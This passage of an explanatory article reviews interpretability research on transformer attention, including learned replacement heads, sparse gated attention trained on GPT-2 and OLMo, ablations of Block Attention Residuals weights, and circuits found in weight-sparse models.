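Many of the new heads are narrower versions of known ones. One performs induction only for the word "you" and corresponds almost equally to two of Pythia's original induction heads. About a quarter of the learned heads also correspond to several original heads. For the prompt "36+62=", Llama's replacement used three heads to fetch each number. For 36, one head responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 was the only number that matched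 all three.

An automated test scored how well descriptions of the heads explained their activity, and did the same for features from autoencoders trained on Pythia's attention outputs. The heads scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in 15. By this measure, the heads are as readable as autoencoder features, which many researchers already use.

However, the gain is mostly in the information the heads carry. He and colleagues let groups of 64 or 128 heads share the same queries and keys to keep accuracy up at a reasonable size. A layer therefore has only 96 or 256 different attention patterns, eight times as many as the original. Most of the new heads were also inactive, and early attempts failed to find heads that build on one another through queries or keys, as induction heads do.

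The new patterns also may not be the model's own. He and colleagues trained the replacement to match outputs, but Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can produce the same output. Matching outputs on many texts narrows the possibilities but doesn't establish that the original layer computed those patterns.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) takes a different approach, keeping the original heads and splitting each one's attention scores using singular vectors, the main directions of a head's matrices. In a toy model, a few of these directions explained a score only when a pair of features relevant to the head was present. In Pythia, the scores of heads in the indirect object circuit generally became easier to explain with a few directions as training progressed.

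### Training a model to use fewer links

Instead of looking for a simple description of a complicated attention layer, one can train the layer to be simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts from a finished model and adds a gate to every link, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

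The function $\sigma$ turns a score into the probability that the gate opens. That probability is 99.3 percent for a score of 5 and 0.7 percent for a score of −5, regardless of the scores at other positions. Unlike a softmax, a gate can close a link completely.

Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, as long as the loss on next-token prediction, $\text{CE}$, stays at or below a target $\tau$:

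$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}|G_\ell| + \lambda\,(\text{CE}-\tau)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $|G_\ell|$ is the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. If the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and training favors closing links. If the loss rises above the target, $\lambda$ grows until the loss falls back to it.

| Model | Text length in training | Original loss | Target loss | Links left open |
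|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Their predictions are slightly worse, since a loss increase of 0.02 or 0.04 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 2 or 4 percent less probability. In GPT-2, the average head keeps fewer than ten links on a text of 64 tokens. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept about 0.4 percent of its links and found hidden sentences about as often as a fully connected version (91.9 against 91.8 percent).

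The remaining links are much easier to follow. To copy a sequence of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads to account for 90 percent of its preference for the right answer, while the sparse version needed only 9, which showed clean induction patterns. Across the main tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 5.4 to 97 times fewer links, but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The training therefore does much more to make individual links readable than to concentrate a task in a few heads.

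It also removes most of GPT-2's attention sink. The sparse model gives the first token almost no attention in the last seven of its 12 layers. This fits the no-op account, because the gates don't redistribute the weight of closed links, so a head with nothing to add can close all of its links.

### Visible weights over layers

A readable pattern is still not proof that the model depends on it, as Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, shows with a different kind of attention. The weights in this study run over earlier layers, not over tokens. Block Attention Residuals replace the residual stream's plain sum with a learned weighted average. If $s_1, \dots, s_S$ are the sources available to a stage, it receives

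$$\alpha_1 s_1 + \dots + \alpha_S s_S, \qquad \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_S = 1$$

The sources are the embedding, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the current unfinished block. The weights $\alpha$ directly show how much the stage takes from each.

Javadov compared two models with 0.6 billion parameters. One learned these weights from scratch. The other was an ordinary Qwen3 model, placed in the same architecture only after training, with a fixed rule that gives the current block a weight of $e^3/(S-1+e^3)$ when there are $S$ sources, or 0.95 for two sources and 0.74 for eight. In this second model, the current block's measured average weight was 0.84, exactly as the rule predicts, so the weights were visible but reflected nothing the model had learned.

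In the trained model, Javadov removed one group of sources at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The task was to look up a value in a short list, with four possible answers.

| Source | Weight, attention | Drop, attention | Weight, feed-forward | Drop, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
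| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Last completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

The last completed block received about 9 percent of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect. In the feed-forward layers, the embedding received less than half as much weight as the current block but had about five times the effect.

The weights were averaged over all layers, but nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the network, so weights from those layers alone might have predicted it better. Another source may also have compensated for the one removed, as with cut links. The figures come from one trained model, which answered only 54 percent of the questions correctly. The wrapped model has no exact counterpart in ordinary attention, since a transformer's attention weights always take part in training.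 Still, the trained model shows that a large average weight need not mean a large effect for layers, as Laya showed for tokens.

### From readable models to ordinary ones

A direct comparison in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* suggests that the links that survive sparse training are mostly not the ones ordinary GPT-2 uses. On two tasks, the sparse and ordinary models shared 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads. How that compares with chance depends on how many heads are counted, because two random sets of 20 of GPT-2's heads would share about 14 percent and two random sets of 60 about 42 percent. For individual links, the overlap was only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads.

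The researchers say that the training reorganises the model rather than just removing unimportant links. The low loss shows that a model can predict text about as well with very few links, but the other links may still have been in use in the original GPT-2, since the model could have moved their functions elsewhere during 1.2 million further training steps.

A readable model may still suggest what to look for in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with nearly all parameters (not attention weights) fixed at zero. At the same loss, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. In one of the sparse models, a single head closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Its key detects an opening quotation mark, its value records whether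 the mark is single or double, and the head copies that value to the end of the string, so both the match and the route can be read from this head.

These sparse models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. The group has begun training sparse models together with maps that translate between their internal vectors and those of a particular ordinary model. This would make the comparison more direct, but the results are preliminary.

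Another of their circuits already led to a prediction about ordinary models. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a head spreads its attention almost evenly over the text and averages a signal for open brackets. This mechanism is simple once one knows what the head averages, although the nearly uniform heatmap looks uninformative. For a given number of open brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give 0.04, less than a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore treat long nested lists as flat, and it did fail to close them correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. They may compute the same kind of average, but long lists could also cause the mistake for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues' explanation of the circuit comes from the sparse model alone.
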